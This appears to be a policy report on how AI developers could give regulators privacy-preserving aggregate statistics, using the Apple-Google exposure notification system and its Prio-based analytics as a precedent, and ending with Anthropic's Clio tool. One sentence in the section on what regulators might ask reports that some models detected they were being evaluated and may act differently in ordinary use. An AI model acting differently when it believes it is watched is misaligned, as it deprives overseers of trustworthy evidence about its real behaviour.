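# Aggregate, privacy-preserving reporting by AI developers to regulators, and the Apple-Google exposure notification precedent

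## How exposure notification worked and what an AI version would look like

Aggregate, privacy-preserving reporting lets an authority learn from totals and rates how people use a system and how it goes wrong, without seeing individual users' records. AI regulators could use something similar. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes governments as having limited visibility into how people use AI systems and with what effects. Much of the missing evidence is in private conversations stored on company servers. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, could compute figures from those conversations and share only the figures.

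In 2020 Apple and Google built exposure notification, a system that warned phone users of possible contact with a person infected with Covid-19 by matching codes on the phone itself. The companies announced it on April 10, 2020 and released it on May 20, when more than 20 countries already had access, according to MacRumors' *Apple and Google Launch COVID-19 Exposure Notification API* (2020). Health agencies built their own apps using functions in the phone's operating system, and later versions let them offer notifications without an app. *Evaluation of the effectiveness of Washington State's digital COVID-19 exposure notification system* (Elder, Arrouzet and colleagues, 2024) counts 28 American states and at least 38 countries that introduced such systems. Most of the states still running one stopped on May 11, 2023, the day the US public health emergency expired, according to *Successful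 COVID-19 exposure notification system shuts down in most states* (Powers, 2023). The software became unavailable everywhere on September 18, 2023, according to Google's *Exposure Notifications API service update*.

### One infection, step by step

Bluetooth contact tracing apps are based on the idea that if two phones exchange strong short-range signals for a while, their owners are probably close enough to infect each other. Early designs differed in where the matching happened. According to Hoepman (2021), in *A Critique of the Google Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN) Framework*, people who tested positive while using Singapore's TraceTogether app sent the health authority every pseudonym their phone had collected, and the authority could turn them back into phone numbers and identities. Apple and Google's design did the matching on the phones instead.

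Google's *COVID-19 Exposure Notification Using Bluetooth Low Energy* describes two strangers, Alice and Bob. If we place them on the timeline that Elder and colleagues use for Washington State, Bob catches the virus on day 0. Within the next three days, he has a long conversation with Alice, who is sitting a few feet away.

Each phone with the system switched on generates a new random 16-byte number every day, called the temporary exposure key. Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020) divides the day into 144 ten-minute intervals. From the day's key and the current interval's number, the phone computes another 16-byte string, the rolling proximity identifier, and broadcasts it over Bluetooth. Anyone who has the key can recompute all 144 of that day's identifiers, but to anyone else they look like unrelated random strings. A shop with a Bluetooth receiver therefore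 cannot tell that the phone passing at noon is the one that passed at ten. The identifier changes about every 15 minutes, at the same time as the phone's Bluetooth address, because an unchanged address would link the old identifier to the new one.

Alice's phone picks up Bob's identifiers and stores each with the time and the signal strength. Each identifier comes with four bytes of encrypted metadata, including the transmission power, which later helps in estimating distance. Google's *Exposure Notification Bluetooth Specification* (2020) recommends broadcasting roughly every quarter of a second and scanning at least every five minutes. The protocol does not use location. So far, only the broadcasts have left either phone. For most users nothing else ever does, because the keys of someone who never tests positive stay on the device.

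Bob takes a test on day 4, and by day 7 he has a positive result and a verification code. The health authority can send the code by text message or email, or give it to him by phone. The code is meant to keep false alarms off the list, but each authority decided how strict the check would be. Washington, for example, also let people get a code by attesting to their own result.

Apple's *Supporting Exposure Notifications Express* and Google's *Public Health Authority Diagnosis Verification Protocol* describe two servers with separate jobs. Bob enters his code, and his phone trades it for a token from the verification server. The phone then computes a fingerprint of Bob's exposure keys (a keyed hash from which nobody can recover the keys) and sends it with the token. The verification server signs the fingerprint and returns a certificate, without ever receiving the keys themselves. After the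 certificate arrives, the phone asks Bob for permission to upload the keys. If he agrees, it sends them with the certificate to the key server, which recomputes the fingerprint, checks the signature and adds the keys to its list without receiving Bob's name.

Bob's upload is tiny. Fourteen daily keys come to 224 bytes, and together with their start times they are enough to regenerate 2,016 identifiers.

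Several times a day, every participating phone downloads the newly published keys. Alice's phone recomputes the 144 identifiers from each key and checks them against the ones it has stored, allowing a difference of up to two hours either way. When it finds Bob's, the operating system calculates a risk score from the day, the length of the contact, the signal strength and the type of diagnosis, using weights chosen by the health authority. If the score is high enough, Alice sees a warning and some advice. The health authority receives no notice. Elder and colleagues explain that Washington's servers could not determine which users had been exposed because phones did the matching.

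### Who could learn what

Alice learns the day of the contact but not Bob's name, though she may still be able to identify him. If she spoke to only one person that day, the date is enough. *Privacy-Preserving Automated Exposure Notification* (Canetti, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) points out that when infected people publish the codes they sent, a contact can in principle recover the exact time of the meeting, and with it perhaps the place and the person. Apple and Google's software gives apps only the day, but the operating system has the exact time, so Bob's privacy here depends on a software restriction rather than cryptography. Bob never finds out whether his upload warned anybody.

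The health authority already has Bob's test result through ordinary medical reporting. From the notification system, it gets the published keys, which every phone can download, and learns how many codes users verified and how many keys they published. Washington could count both exactly. The authority does not get a list of Bob's contacts, and it cannot work out from those counts how many warnings phones displayed. For that, it needed a separate opt-in system, Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA), which supplied noisy totals.

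Apple and Google's documents appear to conflict on what health authorities learn about warnings. Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) states that the companies and external entities do not learn whether a phone showed a warning. But Apple and Google's *Exposure Notifications Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) states that the information the system shares with the health authority once a user receives a warning includes the day, duration and signal strength of the contact. Hoepman's account of the programming interface suggests that both statements could be true, because the operating system gives the match data to the authority's app on the user's phone, and the app determines whether the data leaves the phone. Hoepman argues that nothing in the technology stopped a health authority from building a fully centralized system on top of the framework.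 If that is right, the privacy guarantee depended partly on the companies' approval process and contract terms.

By design, Apple and Google received no identities, locations or contact lists. In the United States, the Association of Public Health Laboratories, not Apple or Google, hosted the national key server. But the two companies controlled the operating systems that stored every key and every received identifier, and they decided which apps could use the system and on what terms. This power brought them into dispute with governments that wanted central records.

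### What an authority can receive, and the tools that protect it

In this report, "holder" means whoever physically keeps the individual-level data. In exposure notification, the holder was the user, who kept the data on a phone. An authority can receive three kinds of information from a holder.

An *individual record* is data about one person, account, conversation or agent run (a task that an AI system carries out through a series of its own actions). One example is the list of contacts that a patient in Singapore sent to the health authority. An *opt-in signal* is information that leaves its holder only if the person it concerns chooses to send it, as Bob did with his keys. An *aggregate* is a count, rate or summary computed from many individual records and released without them, such as the number of warnings that phones in Washington displayed in a week.

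These overlap a little, since Bob's keys are also data about one person. An opt-in signal is distinguished by who made the decision. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes an AI version in which people affected by a system, such as a chatbot or a tool that writes up doctors' appointments, submit reports of specific experiences with it. It found no public mechanism of that kind in mainstream use.

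Taking the names off does not make an aggregate safe. If a town's total rises from 40 to 41 on the day one new person joins, the total has disclosed that person's answer. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on this kind of disclosure; NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes it as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset. Let M be a procedure that computes a statistic with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

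Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values giving more privacy but adding more noise. Delta (δ) loosens the guarantee by a small amount, and setting it to zero gives the strictest version. For example, a yes-or-no survey in which each person answers truthfully with probability three quarters and otherwise gives the opposite answer satisfies the definition with δ = 0 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

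It is not obvious what an epsilon of 1 feels like. *An information theorist’s tour of differential privacy* (2025) helps by restating the definition as a limit on guessing. Suppose someone looks at the published result and guesses whether Bob's true answer was yes. They can err by raising a false alarm or by missing a real yes, and differential privacy requires that

e^ε × (false-alarm probability) + (missed-detection probability) ≥ 1 − δ

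and that the same hold with the two probabilities swapped. Set δ to zero and let the guesser accept a 5 percent rate of false alarms. Blind guessing at that rate would catch 5 percent of the real yeses. With ε = 0.1 the guesser can catch at most 5.5 percent, and with ε = 1 at most 13.6 percent. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, and the inequalities allow a guesser to catch more than 99.9 percent. A system can therefore satisfy differential privacy and protect nobody to speak of, and the value of epsilon always needs checking.

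Differential privacy concerns the output of a computation, while other tools, such as secret sharing, hide the inputs. Secret sharing splits a value into pieces that reveal nothing separately but can be added up to give a total. To report a 1, a phone could pick the random number 37 and send 37 to one server and 65 to another, since 37 + 65 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101. Each server adds up the pieces from all the phones, and the two sums combined give the total. The servers could recover a single phone's value by pooling its pieces, so they must be run by two organizations that will not collude.

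A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. This proof is a form of attestation, which shows cryptographically that a report came from a genuine device or a known program. According to *SpliTEE* (2026), a provider that runs a language model inside such an environment can neither observe the computation nor tamper with it. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a system in which devices upload records of AI use to these environments, and the company can inspect only the differentially private aggregates they produce.

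Keeping a computation's inputs secret and limiting what its output reveals require separate protections. Even if nobody can inspect the computation, the total it produces may still reveal information about one person.

### The same roles in AI

In an AI version, the regulator takes the health authority's place. What takes the phone's place depends on who hosts the model. Some developers publish their models for download, and a person can run one on their own machine, so the usage records need never leave it. A business can run a model in a rented cloud account. Most often, though, people reach a model through the developer's own website or programming interface, and every request passes through the developer's systems. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of monitoring mechanisms, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google all meter each request to their AI services, counting the fragments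 of text that go in and come out.

| Where the records sit | Holder | Authority | Is the holder also the regulated party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure notification: the user's phone | The user | Health authority | No |
| AI on the user's own device | The user | AI regulator | No |
| AI in a business customer's cloud account | The customer | AI regulator | No, unless the customer has duties of its own |
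| AI on the developer's servers | The developer | AI regulator | Yes |

Real arrangements are messier than the rows above because two companies can hold the same conversation, each with its own promises about confidentiality. Stein and colleagues give the example of Duolingo Max, a language-learning product built on OpenAI's GPT-4, where both the app company and the host of the model receive what the learner types. Those confidentiality promises are one reason to consider aggregates. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, notes that obstacles to sharing include activity logs that may contain personal data a company cannot legally pass on without consent, and commitments to business customers that may also prevent it.

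The analogy is weakest in the bottom row. Exposure notification kept contact records from both the companies and the state. A developer that runs its own service already has its users' conversations, so aggregate reporting would shield users from the regulator but not from the developer. Unlike Alice's phone, a developer also has an interest in reporting low numbers, because figures on misuse reflect on it. Stein and colleagues note that a duty to report these figures may create an incentive to detect less misuse.

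### What a regulator might ask

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) identifies regulators' lack of information about realized harms and unanticipated sources of risk as a core impediment to targeted AI regulation. Testing before release cannot fill this gap. Rao and colleagues note that systems do not always perform in real settings as they did in tests, and that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in ordinary use. Their review, drawing on three workshops and 87 papers, sorts the monitoring of deployed systems into six categories, from whether a system still works as intended to whether it promotes human flourishing. A regulator of frontier developers would probably start with four narrower questions.

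The most basic information is how people use the systems. Stein and colleagues propose that governments ask for the number of users and the total number of requests, broken down by industry and region. They also propose asking for the purpose of requests, such as therapy or screening job applicants, and how often applications let a model use tools like a web browser, as a sign of how far it can operate on its own. A concentration of requests in one part of the economy could show that many firms rely on the same few models and so would share the same faults.

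Reports could also cover how often people try to misuse the systems for fraud, cyberattacks or worse. The available data are the requests that a developer declined and the accounts it closed.

The same numbers are hard to use as evidence of whether the developer's safeguards work. A rise in refusals could mean more attempts or a better filter, and the numbers don't include attempts that nobody caught.

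The fourth question is how the systems fail when nobody is attacking them. Failures range from outages, which a host can report as minutes of downtime a month, to false statements and flattery that a user may never recognize as faults. They also include incidents that cause real harm.

Seven of the nine data points that Stein and colleagues list can be reported as counts or rates. The other two are chat logs that users have agreed to share and incident reports. An incident report that describes the cause and circumstances of a single case is an event report, and exposure notification had no equivalent.

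## How health authorities got totals from phones, and what they learned

Health authorities running exposure notification wanted counts and rates too, beginning with how many people the system had warned. Without that number, an authority could hardly tell whether it had set the risk-score threshold too high, which leaves infected people without a warning, or too low, which keeps healthy people at home unnecessarily.

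A health authority could get such totals through ENPA only if it joined the system, and only from users who agreed to take part. Apple and Google built ENPA on Prio, a method for adding up private numbers that Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh of Stanford published in 2017. Mozilla's *Testing Privacy-Preserving Telemetry with Prio* (2018) describes an earlier experiment with Prio in the Firefox browser.

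In the United States, five organizations ran the servers. Apple and Google each received the reports from their own phones. The National Cancer Institute, part of the National Institutes of Health, added up one set of shares. The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit behind the Let's Encrypt website certificates, added up the other. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, combined the two sums and showed the results to the health authorities. In June 2021, ISRG reported that it had aggregated more than two billion measurements and that eleven states and Washington, D.C. were using the system.

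### From one phone to a total

Suppose Alice's phone displayed one warning today. ENPA divides the possible values of each metric into bins, such as "none", "one" and "two or more" for the number of warnings. The phone writes a 1 in the bin that applies and a 0 in the others, which gives 0, 1, 0. It does the same for the other metrics, such as the risk score, and joins the results into one row of bits.

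Next, the phone adds noise to the row by flipping each bit with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). This is randomized response, the same technique as a survey in which one person in four gives the opposite answer, but with far fewer wrong answers. Apple and Google set ε to 8, so a phone flips about one bit in 2,982.

The phone then uses secret sharing to split every bit between ISRG and the National Cancer Institute. ISRG's shares are random numbers. The phone generates them all from one 32-byte seed and sends only the seed, which uses less data.

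Splitting the bits hides them from the servers, which creates a new problem. A broken or malicious phone could put 1,000,000 in a bin and ruin the total, and neither server would notice. So the phone has to attach a proof that every entry is 0 or 1. The proof uses the fact that x(x − 1) equals zero only when x is 0 or 1, and it works like this:

1. The phone constructs a polynomial f whose values at a series of agreed points are the entries in its row, and a polynomial g whose values there are the entries minus one. It multiplies them to get a third polynomial, h. If every entry is 0 or 1, h is zero at all the agreed points.
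2. The phone sends each server a share of the other values needed to reconstruct h. The servers fill in the zeros at the agreed points themselves.
3. Each server computes its shares of f, g and h at a random point that the phone could not have known in advance. The servers exchange the results and check whether f times g equals h.

If an entry is 1,000,000, then f times g is not zero at a point where the servers have set it to zero. The two sides of the equation are then different polynomials, which agree at only a few points, so the check almost always fails. The phone also mixes random values into f and g, so the numbers that the servers exchange reveal nothing about the entries. The proof does not stop a phone from reporting a false value within the limits, such as one warning when it displayed none.

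The phone encrypts one share for ISRG and the other for the National Cancer Institute, and sends both to Apple or Google with an attestation that the phone is a genuine device. The company's server can't read either share. It discards reports that fail the attestation check, removes the internet address and the exact upload time, and passes the shares on in batches.

Each aggregator adds up its shares from the reports that passed the proof, then sends MITRE the sums and a list of the reports it counted. MITRE discards the batch if the two lists differ, since a share without its partner would turn the total into a random number. If they match, MITRE adds the two sets of sums, and the random numbers cancel, leaving the number of 1s in each bin across all the phones.

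### A worked example with 100,000 phones

Some of those 1s are false. Say that 100,000 phones report and 50 of them displayed a warning. Nearly all of the 50 real 1s survive the flipping, and about 33.5 of the 99,950 zeros turn into 1s, so the raw count averages 83.5. Because everyone knows the flip rate, the server can correct for it. With n phones,

corrected count = ((e^ε + 1) × raw count − n) / (e^ε − 1)

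A raw count of 83.5 becomes 50. Because the number of flips varies by chance, the raw count could instead be 90, which would become 56.5. The standard deviation of the number of flips is the square root of n times the flip probability times one minus the flip probability. This is 5.8, which Apple and Google round to 6. About 95 percent of the time, a true count of 50 comes out between 38 and 62. The noise is the same size whatever the true count is, so it hardly affects a count of 5,000 but obscures a count of 5.

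An epsilon of 8 is very weak protection for a single report. The total is much safer, because nobody sees the individual rows and each real 1 is mixed in with false ones from other phones. With 100,000 phones there are about 34 false 1s to hide among, but with 10,000 there are only three. Apple and Google calculated how far the mixing strengthens the guarantee, for several values of delta:

| Phones reporting | False 1s expected in a bin | Epsilon of the total, δ below 1 in 1,000 | Epsilon of the total, δ below 1 in 100,000 |
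|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 7.98 | 8.00 |
| 100,000 | 34 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| 1,000,000 | 335 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 10,000,000 | 3,354 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

These epsilons are upper limits, so the actual protection may be stronger. At an epsilon of 0.84, someone guessing Alice's bit from the total who accepts a 5 percent false alarm rate can identify at most about 12 percent of the real 1s. With only 10,000 phones, the mixing adds almost no provable protection. A small state, or a large one where few people opt in, would get much weaker protection from the same software.

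Adding the noise on every phone also makes the totals less accurate. A trusted party that saw the true count and added noise once could reach an epsilon of 0.84 with a standard deviation of about 1.7. ENPA added more than three times as much noise to avoid relying on such a party. AI developers that already store their users' conversations could add noise once and get more accurate totals, but users and regulators would have to trust them to protect the data and add the noise correctly.

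### The two aggregators must not collude

If ISRG and the National Cancer Institute had pooled their shares, they could have reconstructed every phone's row. The only protection left for the data in those rows would have been randomized response, which leaves nearly every bit unchanged at an epsilon of 8. They still would not have had names, or internet addresses, which Apple and Google had removed. They would probably have needed help from one of those companies to connect a row to a person.

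The cryptography does not prevent this kind of cooperation, so the system relied on separate institutions, with one aggregator belonging to a federal agency and the other to a private nonprofit. ISRG engineer Tim Geoghegan adds in *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* (2022) that the partners put the aggregators on different commercial clouds, Amazon's and Google's, to keep anyone from reassembling the data.

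The scheme required some trust in Apple. Phones have to know which encryption keys really belong to the aggregators, and Geoghegan explains that a certificate authority controlled by Apple certified those keys. Apple also received the encrypted reports from iPhones. A company with both roles could in principle certify its own keys as the aggregators' and read the reports. There is no sign that Apple did so.

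### What Washington State worked out

Washington State had the totals for long enough to estimate its system's effect. Elder and colleagues estimated that the system averted 64,000 Covid-19 cases between March 2021 and February 2022, with a range from 35,000 to 92,000. The state recorded about 1.1 million cases in the same period.

They calculated the figure for each day and each variant of the virus by multiplying five numbers. The last column here gives the values for the Omicron wave, from December 2021 to February 2022:

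| Factor | Source | Omicron wave |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings displayed | ENPA and the verification server | 899,000 |
| Share of warnings that went to infected people | ENPA and the verification server | 2.2% |
| Share of those people who quarantined because of the warning | Survey of users who opened a warning | 56% |
| Share of their onward infections that would have come after the warning | ENPA and the verification server, with published studies of how quickly people infect others | 53% |
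| Cases in the chain that each of those infections would have started | State case counts and genetic sequencing | 7 |

Multiplying down the column gives roughly 41,000, which suggests that most of the benefit came in those three months.

The verification server kept an exact count of users who confirmed a positive test, about 155,000 over the year, but it had no record of which of them had first received a warning. Each phone connected the two events itself and contributed only to totals. ENPA reported how many users confirmed a positive test within ten days of a warning and how many did so without one. This gave Washington an infection rate among warned people without a list of who they were.

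ENPA covered only people who had opted in. For three of the five factors, Elder and colleagues assumed that these people resembled the system's users as a whole. That assumption could be wrong in either direction, because people who volunteer their data may be more careful than others or more diligent about reporting a test. The state had no individual records to check it against. Volunteered data about AI use would raise the same doubt.

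The range of 35,000 to 92,000 doesn't reflect this doubt, because it comes from replacing the 56 percent quarantine rate with 30 percent and then with 80 percent. That rate came from a survey, and Elder and colleagues found that it caused most of the uncertainty in their estimate. People may have exaggerated how well they quarantined, and those who quarantined may have been more likely to answer. The final multiplication by chain length is also questionable, because it assumes that people in a chain would not have caught the virus from somebody else. Without that multiplication, the estimate is 8,700 cases averted directly, with a range of 4,400 to 13,300.

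Privacy noise was a smaller problem. Elder and colleagues warn that counts below 100 varied a lot, and in quiet periods the estimated infection rate among warned users sometimes fell below zero, so they rounded it up to zero. But the system displayed more than a million warnings that year, and noise matters little at that scale. More seriously, ENPA could not link several events to one user, such as two warnings in the same week. It also had no information on age, race or income. The only demographic data came from the survey, whose respondents were more likely to be young, white and non-Hispanic than Washington residents overall.

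The totals did let the state compare the system with human contact tracers. In four weeks at the height of the Omicron wave, the state recorded 201,000 cases. Investigators interviewed 8,200 of those people, which led to 2,300 interviews with contacts. In the same period, 33,000 people confirmed a positive test through the notification system, and phones displayed an estimated 236,000 warnings. These numbers compare the reach of the two methods but not their effect, since a warning on a phone is a much weaker intervention than a conversation with a contact tracer.

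### What California could not measure

California launched its system statewide in December 2020, before ENPA was ready. *Defining Key Performance Indicators for the California COVID-19 Exposure Notification System* (Aronoff-Spencer, Nebeker and colleagues, 2022) lists six things to track through July 1, 2021, from how many people switched the system on to whether it reduced infections.

Health authorities could track the codes closely. The state sent 1,654,201 codes to people who had tested positive, whether or not they used the system. Users opened 446,634 of these and published their keys in only 68,107 cases. The state learned from these counts that many people gave up at the last step.

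They estimated much of the rest from substitute measures. To estimate how many people had received a warning, they counted visits to a web page that users could reach only from the warning, and got about 1.8 visits for each code used. This count included repeat visits and missed anyone who never opened the page. To estimate adoption, they multiplied the number of iPhones that had requested the consent screen by 0.8 and the number of Android downloads by 0.95, to allow for people who never finished switching the system on. Apple's and Google's teams supplied those multipliers, so California's figure of 10.9 million activations rested partly on numbers that it had to take from the companies.

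The system could not measure whether people who received a warning took a test, wore a mask or stayed home, so Aronoff-Spencer and colleagues used surveys. When ENPA arrived, the noise in its data made it hard to estimate how many people were using the system each day. They also judged it infeasible to detect infections among warned users, though Washington later did so with better and broader data. They used a formula from Britain to estimate that California avoided more than 31,000 cases and 600 deaths, and they call the estimate speculative.

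Better cryptography would not have shown health authorities how people responded to warnings. A phone can count the warnings it displays, but it has no record of whether its owner then cancelled plans to see other people. AI developers face a similar problem when the harm from a conversation happens after it ends.

### England and Wales collected more

The National Health Service (NHS) app in England and Wales used Apple and Google's system for matching but had its own analytics. Each working copy of the app sent a small packet of data to a central server every day. The packet had no name or user number, but it included the phone model, operating system version, local authority and postcode district, an area with about 20,000 people on average. Because these were individual records with the identifiers removed, they gave the health authority far more information than ENPA's totals. Apple,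 Google and the British privacy regulator approved the arrangement.

In *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023) used aggregated data from these packets to estimate that the app's contact tracing averted about one million cases (range 450,000 to 1.4 million) in its first year and prevented 9,600 deaths. The method is close to Washington's and has the same weakness, because the range depends on assumptions about how much people reduced risky contacts after a warning. Since the packets came from every working copy of the app, the analysis did not have to assume that a group of volunteers was typical of all users, but it still had to assume that app users and the people they would have infected were typical of England.

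The data also helped with the original problem, choosing sensible settings. An update on October 29, 2020 lowered the risk score needed for a warning and produced 2.9 times as many warnings per reported case, according to Kendall and colleagues. In an earlier analysis, the number of infections prevented rose by a similar factor, 2.4 to 2.8, so the additional warnings seem to have been about as useful as the old ones. The authority could also check whether warnings reached the right people. The odds of reporting a positive test were always at least 2.4 times as high for recently warned users as for others, and in May 2021 they were 77 times as high.

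The later study *Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts* (Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues, 2023) needed more detail than totals because it examined how the risk of infection grows with the length and closeness of a contact. When the app warned somebody, it sent the server a separate packet for each risky period of up to 30 minutes. If that person later reported a positive test, the app sent the same packets again with a marker. By looking for packets that appeared twice, the researchers could tell which contacts were followed by a positive test.

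Ferretti and colleagues found that the chance of a reported transmission rose by 1.1 percent for each hour of contact over the first few hours. Half of all contacts lasted less than about 40 minutes, but half of those that led to an infection lasted more than six hours. People who appeared to share a household accounted for only 6 percent of contacts but 41 percent of transmissions. Public guidance had commonly set the threshold at 15 minutes within two meters. They calculate that contact tracing with a one-hour threshold would have kept more than 80 percent of its effect while sending far fewer people into quarantine.

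ENPA could have produced a table of contact length against later positive tests only if somebody had defined the bins before the phones started counting. With individual packets, researchers could try different groupings and models afterward, but the extra detail reduced privacy. To work out which packets came from the same person, they kept only cases in which exactly one user warned that day had a particular combination of phone model, software version and location. That left 60 percent of the packets, so a few facts about a phone were often enough to single out one person among those warned that day.

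### Running a system that nobody can look inside

Geoghegan's account of operating ENPA is mostly about coordination. The servers belonged to organizations that shared neither a release process nor a calendar. A program on Amazon's cloud needed four exchanges of credentials just to fetch a file from Google's. Geoghegan notes that a mistake in any piece of this setup could undermine the privacy the cryptography was meant to provide.

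Debugging was harder still. Engineers usually investigate a strange total by looking at the records behind it, but in ENPA a corrupted share looks exactly like a valid one, by design. A full test involved at least three organizations, because it needed two phones to simulate an exposure, a server at Apple or Google, and both aggregators. The differential privacy noise also made every test come out differently, so engineers had to build special versions of the phone software with the noise switched off.

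A regulator that wanted AI developers to report this way would have to pay for similar work, and pay an independent organization to run the second aggregator for years. ENPA was developed during a pandemic, which made the work urgent.

### The technique after the pandemic

Prio remained in use after exposure notification ended. ISRG turned its part of the system into a general service, which it renamed Divvi Up in December 2021, and Mozilla became a user. Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) announces a plan to measure some Firefox use with the service. One share of each measurement goes to an aggregator at Divvi Up and the other to an aggregator at Mozilla, which also receives the final total. The organization that wants the data can therefore run one of the two aggregators, as long as someone independent runs the other.

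Engineers from ISRG, Cloudflare and Mozilla began writing a common standard in February 2021 (Geoghegan, 2024, *The Distributed Aggregation Protocol*). The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, adopted it as a working draft in March 2022. In February 2024 Geoghegan hoped that the protocol was nearly finished, but it was still a draft in October 2026, when the editors published version 20. *In-Band Task Provisioning for DAP* (Wang and Patton, 2026), an extension to the protocol with one author from Apple and one from Cloudflare, proposes a simpler way to set up new measurements.

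The draft standard, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026), has protections that matter for any regular report to a regulator. It requires a minimum number of reports before anyone can collect a total, and it allows each batch to be collected only once. Without the second rule, somebody could collect a total, wait for one more report, collect the total again and subtract to find out what the new report contained.

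Prio works well for numbers within known limits but badly for free text. A companion draft, *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (2026), therefore includes a second method, Poplar, which finds the most common strings, such as popular web addresses. Poplar doesn't help much with conversations, because hardly any two are identical. A developer would first have to sort each conversation into a category, such as "medical advice" or "attempted fraud", and Prio could then count the conversations in each category. Any sorting mistakes would carry over into the totals.

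The proofs cannot detect such mistakes. Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues distinguish validity from correctness. In their example, the protocol can ensure that a user reports a time between 0 and 60 seconds, but if the task took 30 seconds and the user's software reports 60, the false value is included in the total. They say any measurement system has this problem, and they do not try to solve it.

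## The view that aggregates can tell regulators much of what they need

A regulator can tolerate some misclassified conversations in a total when its question is about a large population, and supporters of aggregate reporting argue that many AI policy questions are. In 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections anywhere in the world, shortly after researchers found that leading chatbots gave wrong information about voting in the United States. Nicholas argues in *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) that whether the ban prevented more confusion than it caused depends on how many people had been asking Gemini about elections. Outsiders had no data on that number, and a single chat, however alarming, would not have answered the question.

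Nicholas wrote the report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington. It starts from NIST's definition of risk, which combines the probability of an event with the damage it would do. Testing before release can show that a harm is possible but reveals little about how often it happens, and intuition is a poor way to estimate that. For example, parents and teachers expected ChatGPT to cause a surge of cheating in schools, but early research found that high school students were cheating no more than before.

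Supporters also think the conversations are too sensitive to hand over. People ask chatbots for medical advice, treat them as therapists and paste in their employers' source code. Nicholas warns that people may give up beneficial uses of AI if they fear outside researchers will see what they typed. The objection seems stronger when a government is reading, because it can prosecute people for what it finds.

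The last argument is that aggregate reporting is practical, because companies already run software that turns huge numbers of conversations into summaries. Few supporters want regulators to rely on aggregates alone. Stein and colleagues put incident reports first among their recommendations, and Nicholas also wants users to be able to donate their chats to researchers.

### From privacy technology to usage statistics

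The proposal grew out of work on privacy technology. In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) applied a framework called structured transparency to AI. Some of them had introduced the framework in 2020. It aims to let people use information only for an agreed purpose. That is hard because useful facts usually come bundled with others. A driver's license proves that its owner is old enough to enter a bar, but it also shows the bouncer a name and address. Whoever receives information can also copy it. Giving everything to a trusted overseer creates a new party that could misuse it.

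Bluemke and colleagues distinguish between the privacy of a computation's inputs, the privacy of its output, and the means of verifying each. ENPA fits this scheme well because it uses secret sharing, noise and proofs. One use they suggest for AI is close to aggregate reporting. The owner of a model in a therapy app could check that its answers met quality guidelines without learning anything about a particular user. They noted that the field lacked, at the time, the general-purpose software needed to use input-privacy techniques widely.

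In August 2024 Nicholas found that no major AI company had publicly shared chat logs with outside researchers or published meaningful figures on usage. Nicholas proposed, among other remedies, that companies publish summary statistics on areas such as health care and education, after asking experts in those fields what to count. Nicholas also warned that a company could keep its methods opaque and use the figures to serve its own interests.

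Stein and colleagues then proposed the idea to governments. They modeled regular reporting on the aggregated data that payment companies give Britain's Office for National Statistics. Supporters don't expect regulators to read individual records of AI use, just as the statistics office isn't expected to read individual card statements.

### How Anthropic Insights works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which Anthropic published in December 2024, describes such a tool in detail. The company now calls it Anthropic Insights. Suppose the tool's sample includes a conversation in which a tenant asks Claude for help getting a deposit back from a landlord.

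1. Claude reads the conversation and answers questions that a researcher has written, such as "what task is the user working on?" Anthropic calls each question a facet. The instructions tell Claude to leave out private information, so the answer might be "write a letter asking a landlord to return a deposit". Ordinary code works out simpler facets, such as the number of messages.
2. Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the answers into clusters.
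3. The software drops every cluster that contains too few conversations or too few accounts. It has to check accounts as well because one tenant could have fifty conversations about the same deposit.
4. Claude looks at examples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again under instructions to leave out private details.
5. Claude reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

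The software arranges what remains in a hierarchy. An analyst might start at "legal help", move down to "disputes over rental deposits" and see how many conversations fall under each.

These protections are heuristic. Tamkin and colleagues explain that differential privacy is difficult to apply to rich written descriptions, so they instead tested the system on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. Such a test shows how the system handles ordinary data, but it can't establish the most a determined attacker could extract, and researchers have since published an attack on Clio.

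Tamkin and colleagues also tested the system's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94 percent in the right broad category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, a million would cost about $490, so most of a regulator's expense would be staff time.

Anthropic also uses the tool to enforce its own rules. For that purpose it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorized staff can trace results back to accounts. In one case the tool found a large cluster of requests, spread across many accounts, for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found that somebody was coordinating them and removed them. This supports the case for aggregates, because a reviewer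 reading one chat at a time would have missed the pattern, although staff still needed individual records to confirm the abuse.

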